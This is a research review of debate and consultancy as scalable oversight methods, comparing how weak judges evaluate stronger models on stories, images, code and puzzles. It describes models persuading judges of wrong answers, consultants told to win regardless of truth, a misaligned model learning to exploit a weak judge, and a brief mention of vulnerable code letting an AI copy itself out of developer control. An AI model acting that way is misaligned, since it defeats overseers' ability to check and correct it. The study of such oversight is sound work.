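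As models improve, it gets harder for debate to raise the judge's overall accuracy. If the model is right 99% of the time, a protocol that lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point on correct answers has to raise it by 99 points on wrong ones to break even. Overall accuracy will then favor whichever protocol makes the judge most trusting, even though the judge's purpose is to catch the remaining 1%.

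### Why accepting wrong answers is worse in training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that when the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. According to the same paper, consultancy makes judges agree more often whether or not the answer is right.

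The invented judges above illustrate this. With consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. If those rates held for answers to the same question, a model that replaced a wrong answer with the correct one would raise its chance of a reward by only 5 percentage points. With debate, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so the model would gain 30 points. A judge who always agrees gives the model no reason to change its answer. When the model chooses the correct answer 88% of the time, the judge who always agrees has the highest overall accuracy but is useless for training, while the debate judge has the lowest accuracy but gives the strongest incentive to be correct.

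If a model believes something false and can persuade the judge of it, training will reward the false belief and make the model more likely to repeat it. Kenton and colleagues call this amplification, and they concluded that open consultancy with a weak judge risks amplifying the model's mistakes, while open debate is less likely to do so.

Rejecting correct answers does harm training. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with an average, so withholding a reward acts as a penalty. A judge that often rejects correct answers that are hard to explain will push the model toward answers that are easy to defend. The difference between the two errors is therefore smaller than it first appears, although a judge that can't tell right from wrong is still the more serious problem.

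Roger commented that he wasn't surprised by open consultancy's poor results when the consultant was mistaken. He thinks of it as a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't catch errors that the model itself doesn't recognize. It may suit a developer who worries that a knowledgeable model will lie, but catching sincere mistakes requires a method that can challenge the model.

### Harder questions and a forced opponent

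The split between right and wrong answers has a weakness, because the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong are probably harder than average for the judge too. Kenton and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared open and assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate with both when the consultant defended the correct answer, but they did worse with open consultants when the consultant defended the wrong one. The researchers suspect that difficulty is the reason, since assigned consultants defend wrong answers to easy questions as often as to hard ones.

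Letting the model choose its side doesn't undermine the comparison between open consultancy and open debate, because the researchers split the results of both by the same answers from the same model. But it leaves unclear why judges accept so many wrong answers from an open consultant. The judge may lack the knowledge to object, or the consultant may argue better because it believes what it says, as the results on moral dilemmas suggest. Researchers could separate these explanations by having two models defend the same wrong answer when only one of them believes it.

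The split also leaves few questions to analyze. Gemini Pro 1.5 was wrong on about 46 extractive questions, 102 closed questions and 37 image questions. For a judge who is right half the time and gives one verdict per question, the margins of error would be about ±14, ±10 and ±16 points. A difference as large as the hypothetical 30 points would still be detectable, but the exact size of debate's advantage on each task type is uncertain.

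Part of the reason debate does worse when the model is right may be that the antagonist must disagree. On the extractive tasks, it had to argue against a correct answer 88% of the time. An honest reviewer would have agreed with most of those answers, giving the judge less reason to doubt them. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a fully open debate, in which both debaters could argue for the same answer, might improve accuracy further. In 2026, researchers working on code and logic used critics that are free to agree.

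In the filtered transcripts, the consultant never chose its side either. It was instructed to defend an answer that happened to match its own, and the judge couldn't know this because the researchers filtered the transcripts after the verdicts. A judge told that the consultant was defending its own answer might have trusted it more, which would have helped when the consultant was right and hurt when it was wrong. Roger had warned against giving the judge this information during training. A judge that learns the expert is usually right could end up giving it the maximum reward every time, leaving the expert nothing to learn from. He recommended that the judge score each justification as if someone else had picked the side at random.

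## 2025: scoring a protocol by whether it rewards the truth

Assigned and open consultancy can give very different accuracy figures for the same judge, because accuracy depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 90% when the consultant defends it and 40% when the consultant defends the wrong answer. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's average probability on the correct answer is 65%. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, the average is 85%, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

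Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing protocols. They gave the example of an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it defended the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols that use a weak judge on accuracy, even though its judge never checks the answer.

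They also objected to using the unaided judge as a baseline. When debaters can read an article that the judge can't, the judge has more information after a debate than before it, and there is no obvious way to adjust for that.

### The agent score difference

Instead of asking how often the judge is right, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ask how much more reward a model would earn by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They run each question twice, once with the model defending each answer. Let t be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the model defend it, and f the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the model defend that. The *agent score difference* is

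ASD = ln t − ln f = ln(t/f).

For the judge above, t is 0.9 and f is 0.6, so the score is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. A score of 0 means the model gets the same reward whether it lies or tells the truth, and a negative score means it gets a higher reward for lying. OpenTrust scores 0 because the judge fully believes either answer.

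The unaided judge also gets a score, for which the model's reward is the probability that the judge already gave to the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this to ordinary supervised learning from the judge's labels. An unaided judge that gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the same judge's score falls to 0.41 after a consultancy, the consultant has cut the incentive to be truthful by about half.

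When two copies of one model debate with simultaneous speeches, a single transcript covers both cases, because one copy always defends the truth and the other the falsehood. The judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1, so the score depends only on how sure the judge is of the true answer. For this kind of debate, the new measure and accuracy give much the same information, so the disagreement is about consultancy.

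### How far the measure departs from accuracy

A logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so the team reported its results with Brier scores, which use squared errors instead. Their published formula for this version simplifies to

ASD = 2(t − f),

which runs from −2 to 2.

In this form, the measure is closer to accuracy with assigned sides than the criticism suggests. If a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the truth is ½ + ½(t − f). The Brier version is four times the amount by which that average exceeds 50%, so the two measures always rank protocols in the same order. Ordinary accuracy counts verdicts instead of averaging probabilities, which can shift the figures somewhat. The even split may be artificial, but it is a reasonable way to measure how well a judge separates true claims from false ones.

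The logarithmic version penalizes judges more for believing whatever they hear. A debate that leaves the judge 65% sure of the truth scores ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The consultancy in the example also averages 65% with assigned sides, but scores 0.41. If a developer used the judge's probability directly as the model's reward, telling the truth would earn an extra 0.3 under either protocol. The strength of the incentive therefore depends partly on how the developer turns the judge's belief into a reward.

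The measure also depends on how well the model lies when a prompt tells it to, though not on how often it would lie. If a model defends false answers clumsily, as the consultants did in the abandoned New York University experiment on code, f will be low and consultancy will look safer than it is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on current models simulating dishonesty reasonably well.

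### A test with calculators

The experiment used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues had also used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which had to answer without first working through the problem. This probably lowered its unaided score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without a calculator. DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one, because its tool calls were unreliable. The judge never had a calculator. In earlier studies, the stronger side's advantage over the judge had been a text hidden from the judge, greater ability or room to reason privately. Kenton and colleagues had suggested also testing access to tools.

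The team compared an unaided judge, consultancy, debate, and a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single argument for one answer and can't reply. Propaganda stands in for RLHF. They ran consultancy and debate with two or four turns, and varied who spoke first in consultancy and whether debaters spoke at the same time. The last column below shows the scores converted with the simplified formula.

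| Protocol | Agent score difference (maximum 2) | Average probability on the truth, sides assigned evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate did best in all four versions, and neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference. But its lead over the unaided judge is only 3 to 5 percentage points, about the size of the gains that were hard to confirm on closed tasks in 2024. With 100 questions, luck in the choice of questions could shift the unaided judge's result by up to about 8 points. Comparing protocols on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, but the results table gives no margins of error. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop at the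 machine learning conference ICLR, and describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

The poor result for consultancy is much too large to be luck. The team attributes it to judges being easier to manipulate when they talk with the consultant, at least when the judge is GPT-4o mini. The instructions may also have contributed by leading consultants to lie more freely. The consultant's prompt said that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The model writing a one-sided argument received the debaters' prompt, which asked it to find a plausible reading of the question that would make its answer right.

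The experiment also shows little about tools. The reported averages combine agents with and without calculators, and the team draws no separate conclusion about them. Calculators were also of little use on these questions, because they can't settle disputes over conceptual errors, such as misreading which number to subtract. The team instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to prefer such errors when writing the wrong answers and to avoid arithmetic slips, which a debater with a calculator would rarely make. The team suggests using harder mathematics, with code execution, web search or formal verification as the tools. Carro and colleagues prefer to define the gap by general benchmark rankings, because these reflect a broader range of abilities, including persuasion, than access to a tool does.

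Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report that more persuasive debaters have a stronger incentive to be truthful. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judgments. Sudhir's team measures persuasiveness by the reward an agent expects when it leans toward whichever side earns the higher reward. In simultaneous debates, both this expected reward and the agent score difference depend only on how confident the judge is in the truth, so some of the correlation follows from the definitions. With logarithmic scoring and the team's settings, raising the judge's confidence from 60% to 90% raises the score difference from 0.41 to 2.20 and the expected reward from −0.67 to −0.33. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters on their wins against other models. The new trend is also based on only five agent setups.

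### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's chance of picking the right side changes as debaters become more capable in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They tested 13 models on 20 questions from each of four datasets in the 2024 comparison, hiding any article from the judge. They rated each model as a judge and as a debater, then compared both ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters, which makes sense if a stronger model argues both sides better. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ ability made little difference to either rating.

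From the fitted trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 rating points ahead of the judge, and that the rate approaches 50% as the gap grows. The estimates for the study's three other oversight games were lower, between 9% and 14%, but a judge who guesses at random succeeds half the time in a debate and almost never in the other games. The 400-point estimate is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. The ratings also don't include judges working alone, so they don't show whether debate helped or hurt.

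### The 2024 results under each measure

Kenton and colleagues recorded verdicts rather than probabilities, but the share of consultants that the judge accepted can stand in for t and f. Most of their conclusions stay the same with the Brier formula.

| Comparison in 2024 | Judge accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and assigned consultancy, text tasks | Debate ahead | Debate ahead |
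| Debate and unaided judge, article hidden | Debate ahead for three of four judges | Same |
| Debate and unaided judge, closed tasks | Small gain, no gain or loss, depending on the judge | Same |
| Open debate and open consultancy, text tasks | Consultancy ahead or about equal | Debate ahead |

Only the last row changes. The agent score difference always uses both runs of a question, so assigned and open consultancy are the same protocol and get the same score. Open consultancy was highly accurate because its consultant was usually right, and the new measure does not depend on how often the consultant is right.

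The new measure doesn't make debate look better on closed tasks. It also doesn't remove the advantage of hidden information, because an unaided judge who hasn't read the story still scores close to 0.

The agent score difference is the more relevant measure for choosing a training method, because training responds to differences in reward. In a 2026 study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on a judge's verdicts. Its accuracy rose even when they prompted it to be misaligned, and it rose more with a critic than without. When the judge was weaker, only the model without a critic soon learned to exploit it. The study measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which gives no credit to a judge that accepts everything. The macro-F1 score used in a 2026 study of code and logic also penalizes such a judge but still gives it some credit. Since averages can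 hide rare failures, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at the questions with the lowest scores. A single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.

Accuracy on the model's own answers is the better measure when somebody will act on the verdict. A doctor who consults a model needs to know how often the final answer is right, which depends on how often the model is right. Accuracy also matters when the model is sincerely mistaken, because a reward for telling the truth can't guide a model that doesn't know the truth. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers consider open consultancy as a baseline, and test whether more time or computing power helps a judge who starts with the wrong answer.

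## 2025: image questions for judges that cannot see the image

On the image task in the 2024 comparison, the judge saw the same pictures as the debaters, and debate made no significant difference. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) instead had vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) argue about a picture in front of a text-only judge. They posted the study in May 2025 and published a revised version in November as *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Debate beat both consultancy and the individual models. This looks like another case of debate helping when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but other features of the design could also explain the result.

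### Debating only what the models dispute

The debaters were Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, four open models of about 7 billion parameters each. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning skills distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It was larger than any debater, so its only disadvantage was that it could not see the images. The May version describes weaker models supervising stronger ones, while the November version mostly describes blind models supervising sighted ones.

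The questions came from three public datasets:

- MME: 2,374 yes/no questions about what a picture shows
- MMMU: 847 college-level multiple-choice questions, from the dataset that Kenton and colleagues had used
- MathVista: 540 questions that require mathematical reasoning about a figure

Each model first answered every question alone. For each of the six pairs of models, the researchers kept only the questions on which the two answers differed, which left about 8,700 debates. Each model defended its own answer, so the researchers did not have to assign any model a wrong answer to defend. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, but both can be wrong on a multiple-choice question, so there the judge could also pick an option that neither had defended.

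Each debater wrote a description of the image. In the first round, each listed relevant observations and argued from them, and in the second, each rebutted its opponent. The judge rated every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and credibility, and kept only those with the top score on all three. It then checked them against the debater's own description before choosing an answer.

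This check is much weaker than the verified quotations it replaces from the story experiments. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but here the judge could only check whether a debater contradicted itself, so a debater that consistently described the wrong picture would pass. In one published verdict, the judge discounted a debater's claims about gray cars because its description mentioned only clouds and sky. In another example, two models disagreed about whether a shaded map showed more hospital beds per person in New Jersey or Georgia. Each model changed its answer about which state was darker between the first and second rounds, and the judge had no map to check.

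In the consultancy version, one model defended its own answer to each of the same disputed questions, and the judge could question it. This setup is open consultancy, the stronger of the two baselines from 2024.

### Accuracy on the disputed questions

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns cover only the disputes that involved the model in that row.

| Model | Alone, MME | Alone, MMMU | Alone, MathVista | Alone, disputed questions | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
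|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 70.1 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-D | 73.2 | 41.8 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 74.6 | 46.4 | 68.5 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.9 | 46.8 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

The judge did best after a debate in every row, but the gains over the single models are smaller than they look because a debate can't change an answer both models already share. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with any given opponent on about 37% of the questions, so its 5.5-point gain amounts to about 2 points over the full set.

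The judge did not always beat the better of the two debaters. On MME, Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 73% of its disputes with Molmo-O, a figure calculated from their overall scores and the number of disputes. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy fell for pairs this unequal. The judge helped most on MMMU, where no model did well alone.

The paper plots how often each model convinced the judge but doesn't report how often it did so with a wrong answer. The plots and the table together give a range for Molmo-O. As a consultant, it was right on 30.7% of the disputed questions and convinced the judge more than half the time, so it must have won with a wrong answer in at least 19% of its consultancies. The upper limit is 53.5%, the share of its consultancies in which the judge was wrong. Molmo-D and LLaVA-OneVision also won more than half of their consultancies while being right less than half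 the time.

In debates, by contrast, models won about as often as they were right. The rules explain part of this difference. Two consultants with opposite answers can both convince the judge in separate conversations, but only one debater can win. On yes/no questions, the two debaters' win rates must add up to 100%, and so must their accuracies. More informatively, a model's win rate tended to rise with its accuracy in debates but not in consultancies. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, winning fewer debates on the datasets where it was more accurate.

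### Training the vision models on the judge's verdicts

The judge model then rewrote each verdict as a short explanation of the answer, worded as if the writer could see the image. The researchers fine-tuned vision-language models to produce these explanations, training on two datasets and testing on the third. No person labeled any of the data.

The November version reports the following accuracy, in percent, over all the questions in the three datasets.

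| Model | Before training | After training on consultancies | After training on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL did not take part in the debates, so the explanations were useful to models other than those that produced the arguments. The May version covered only the two LLaVA models and reported average gains of 6.8 and 4.3 points across the three datasets.

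It is less clear that debate caused the improvement. The judge was right in only about 59% of debates, and the researchers used its verdicts on all the disputed questions, so roughly two in five explanations defended a wrong answer. Training on consultancies, whose verdicts were less accurate, still produced most of the gain for three of the four models. Those models may have mainly learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model's writing, and only partly which answers were right. The best evidence for debate comes from LLaVA-1.5, which got worse when trained on consultancies.

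Most of the improvement came from MME, which supplies nearly two-thirds of the questions. On MathVista, Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0% after training on debates and to 47.6% after training on consultancies.

### Was the hidden image the reason?

The 2025 study used the debaters' own accuracy as its baseline. It did not measure the judge's accuracy without help, which was the baseline Kenton and colleagues used. Debate may have helped in 2025 because the judge depended on the debaters for information, as it had on the stories, but that is hard to confirm without the missing comparison.

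That omission matters because the judge probably reasoned better than the debaters. One sample MMMU question, which comes with a picture, asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from given numbers of atoms. Anyone who remembers saccharin's chemical formula can answer it without the picture. On such questions the judge may have used its own knowledge to correct the smaller models, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are weaker than the models they oversee.

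The restriction to disputed questions explains much of debate's lead over consultancy. In 2024, debate's advantage over open consultancy came from catching the consultant's wrong answers, and Adhikari and Lapata kept the questions on which a consultant was most likely to be wrong. Their results fit the same pattern, with debate's lead falling from 12.8 points when the consultant was right 31% of the time to 7.0 at 38%, 3.3 at 45% and 0.6 at 55%. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but on an ordinary mix of questions, where Qwen2.5-VL was right 73% of the time, consultancy might well have matched debate.

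Using two different models instead of two copies of one may also have helped. Each had its own strengths, and the judge received two independent descriptions of the picture in a debate but only one in a consultancy. A fairer comparison would give the judge descriptions from two consultants who never respond to each other, since that arrangement closed most of the gap on the stories.

Letting the models choose their sides explains less, because the consultants also defended their own answers, though it did avoid the clumsy lying that had weakened earlier experiments. The most direct test would be to run the same debates with the same judge, once with the image and once without it. Adhikari and Lapata tested only the judge without the image, and suggest that future work give the judge partial access to it.

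### Debates before a judge that can see

*Debate with Images*, a 2026 study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, did find gains when the judge had the image, although on the unusual task of detecting deception. Fang, Hou and colleagues at Peking University define deception as an answer that misrepresents what the model's own reasoning shows it understood. In one scenario, an assistant writes promotional copy for a beach and leaves out the pollution visible in the photograph.

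The judge received the image, the model's reasoning and its answer. One debater argued that the answer was deceptive and the other that it wasn't, and both could support their claims by zooming in on the image or marking it. The table shows the percentage of 582 cases in which the verdict matched expert labels.

| Model | Judge alone | Best method without debate | Debate in words only | Debate with visual evidence |
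|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

Debate may have improved GPT-4o's accuracy partly by making it more suspicious. The error rates that Fang and colleagues report imply that about 71% of the cases were deceptive, so a judge that called everything deceptive would have scored 71%. GPT-4o alone scored lower because it missed half of the deceptions. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, still rose from 0.30 to 0.46 with debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was 0.52 both with debate and with the best method without debate, so the stronger judge gained little.

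The study also included questions from HallusionBench that can't be answered without the picture. Debate with visual evidence beat the best method without debate by 0.5 to 2.7 points, about as much as debate added on closed text tasks in 2024. The study has no consultancy condition, and it reports each result under one model's name instead of pairing a weak judge with stronger debaters. It is good evidence that debate can help a judge that can see the image, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the debaters are much stronger than the judge.

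Results on ordinary image questions were less encouraging. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a way to improve answers, without a weaker judge overseeing the debaters. Every model saw the image. Adversarial debate, which forces one model to oppose another, had clearly lower average accuracy on six image datasets than a single model for three of the five models tested (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 45.2% to 39.0%). Accuracy was about the same for one model and 2.4 points higher for the weakest. Cooperative debate, in which models with different reasoning strategies discussed the question, beat a single model by 0.1 to 6.0 points. Li and colleagues also examined 100 failures, some of them from cooperative debates. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistakes, and in 17, a correct answer had come up but was not selected.

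A judge that receives an image may also make little use of it. According to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), access to the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark of answer comparisons and less than 5% on another. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer even when it conflicted with the image. But they could often answer the question correctly when asked directly, so the problem was how they judged.

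The usual test of whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image, leave the text alone and record whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) explains that a low score can come from a judge that never looks at the image or from one that looks but can't make out the edited detail. It proposes planting a visual error and checking whether the judge catches it more often than a judge without the image would. A judge that can't make out a detail depends on the debaters for it almost as much as a judge without the image does, which blurs the line in debate research between hidden information and a capability gap.

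## 2026: code, logic and mathematics with the evidence in view

The image studies left open whether debate helps a weaker judge who can see everything the debaters see. In 2026 a small group at Palaestra Research tested this on code, logic puzzles and mathematics, where it could check every answer automatically. In February the group reported that debate usually made the judge less accurate. By June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that it helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The group had changed the tasks, the models, the form of debate and how it scored the judge, so no single change explains the reversal.

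### February: judges who endorsed too much

In the February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako replaced multiple-choice questions with tasks in which the models wrote their own solutions. Some were Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench+, the researchers' cleaned-up version of an existing benchmark with automated tests. Others were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B.

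In one form of debate, two models each wrote a solution and argued about both. In the other, one model wrote a solution and discussed it with a critic. The judge could rule that everyone was right or that everyone was wrong. The researchers compared each form with a consultancy, in which the models defended their solutions without responding to anyone, and with a judge that saw only the solutions.

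The 16 comparisons of debate with consultancy combined two sets of tasks, two model families, two forms of debate, and either one or four drafts per speech. Debate was less accurate in 11, tied in 4 and more accurate in 1. Seeing a stronger model's solution helped the judge, but hearing arguments about it didn't, since judges who saw only the solutions did as well or better in nearly every case.

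The worst result came when two copies of GPT-5-mini debated their programming solutions. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after a consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave on the solutions alone, while consultancy changed 4.6%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the judge less accurate.

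The 2024 studies could not have found this failure, because one of the two answers in their debates was always correct and a judge could safely assume so.

Debate beat consultancy only on ARC-AGI with a single solution and a critic. When the GPT-5 models wrote one draft of each speech, judges were right 72.6% of the time with debate and 78.0% with consultancy. Choosing the best of four drafts raised debate to 80.1%, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions, and lowered consultancy to 75.0%. The smaller Qwen models showed a similar shift on the same puzzles. On the programming tasks, the extra drafts favored consultancy by about 2 points. Best-of-four selection had made no significant difference to accuracy in 2024, so the ARC-AGI result was a first hint that training debaters might help on hard tasks, though Elasky and Nakasako called that speculative.

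### Faulty tests

The group later blamed much of February's worst result on the benchmark. The February cleanup had found 171 broken tests and 208 ambiguous task descriptions among the 1,140 original tasks. A more thorough review, reported in May in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found flaws in 646 of those tasks.

In one task, a program has to generate a value for each date in a range, including the start and end dates. The range from January 1 to January 10 contains ten days, but the test expected nine values. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted both. The experiment therefore counted both solutions as wrong and the judge's decisions as errors.

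Errors like this could hurt debate more than the other protocols, because a debater who clearly explains why its program meets the description will persuade the judge of something true that the test counts as false. But the group switched to other benchmarks for its main experiments, so it didn't test whether debate does better on the repaired tasks.

### Proposer-critic debate

For the May study the group kept only the form of debate with one solution. Two authors who each want approval for their own solution have little reason to engage with each other. One *proposer-critic debate* has four steps:

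1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether to agree or disagree, and explains why. It can't change sides later.
3. The proposer and critic speak at the same time in each of two further rounds.
4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The critic may agree with the proposer, unlike the antagonist in the open debates of 2024. Its instructions describe the exchange as a collaborative code review that both sides can win. The baseline is open consultancy. The researchers also ran each protocol without the later speeches, so the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

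The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the February puzzles. The judge could read the problem and the solution but couldn't run the code.

Because accuracy favors a judge who always agrees with a good proposer, the group used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. For each category,

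F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a solution that the judge correctly places in the category, a false alarm is one it wrongly places there, and a miss is one it wrongly leaves out. Elasky and colleagues describe a judge that always agrees with a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is also 60.8%. Its F1 on correct solutions is 2 × 0.608 / (2 × 0.608 + 0.392), or about 0.756. Its F1 on incorrect solutions is 0, because it never identifies one. The average of the two scores is 0.378, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

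### Which pairings gained

The May study paired five stronger models with weaker judges from the same developer. The solo scores in the table are the share of tasks each model solved without help. The last column is debate's lead over consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Debater (solo score) | Judge (solo score) | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
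| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in two. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, debate's lead in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so its gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

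Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepted wrong solutions, as a share of all questions, fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus. Among wrong solutions only, the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, and for Opus 4.5 the rate fell from about 70% to 47%. The share of correct solutions that judges rejected changed by less than 3 points.

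The Gemini result is the most relevant to supervising a stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight by itself, but after a debate it misjudged only 8.3% of the solutions. It could check a proposed rule against the example grids even when it couldn't find the rule itself. Debate was originally proposed to give judges this kind of help.

Letting the proposer defend its solution had mixed effects on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected a correct solution on 10.8% of questions when it saw only the solution, and on 0.8% when it also saw the proposer's explanation. But the explanations also led it to accept more wrong solutions. Adding a critic's objections reduced these wrong acceptances without bringing back the wrong rejections.

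### When a critic is useful

The researchers first guessed that debate helps because models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but classified finished solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. However, they were better at checking in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so this can't explain why debate worked in some pairings and not others.

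*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes instead that the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and that the judge must check the critic's claims. The next table gives the evidence for both conditions. The macro-F1 scores for critics come from the error rates in the paper, and the checking rates are the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own verification.

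| Judge | Critic's score | Judge's score, solution only | Judge's score after debate | Checking after consultancy | Checking after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

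In the top three rows, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge alone, and debate brought the judge roughly up to the critic's level. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, or worse, so it could not help. Those two judges also checked less when they had a critic's statement to read. The gpt-oss judge checked 16% of the time and the small Qwen judge 25% when they had only the critic's opening statement.

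In one programming task, a critic helped the larger Qwen judge catch a bug. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program treated n as the smallest possible total, but the smallest is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, filled in a table of checks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input that neither side had run, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

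In another task, the gpt-oss proposer's program worked for every input except n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table that wrongly listed a special case for n = 0 in the program, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The checking rates are rough estimates. Claude Opus scored the transcripts against a questionnaire, with 51 to 89 transcripts for each code judge under each protocol, and no person has checked its scoring. It also scored transcripts from an Opus judge, which could have made it lenient. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large for these problems to explain, but smaller differences may not mean much.

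The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary or whether the critic's advantage alone would be enough. The researchers describe the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings.

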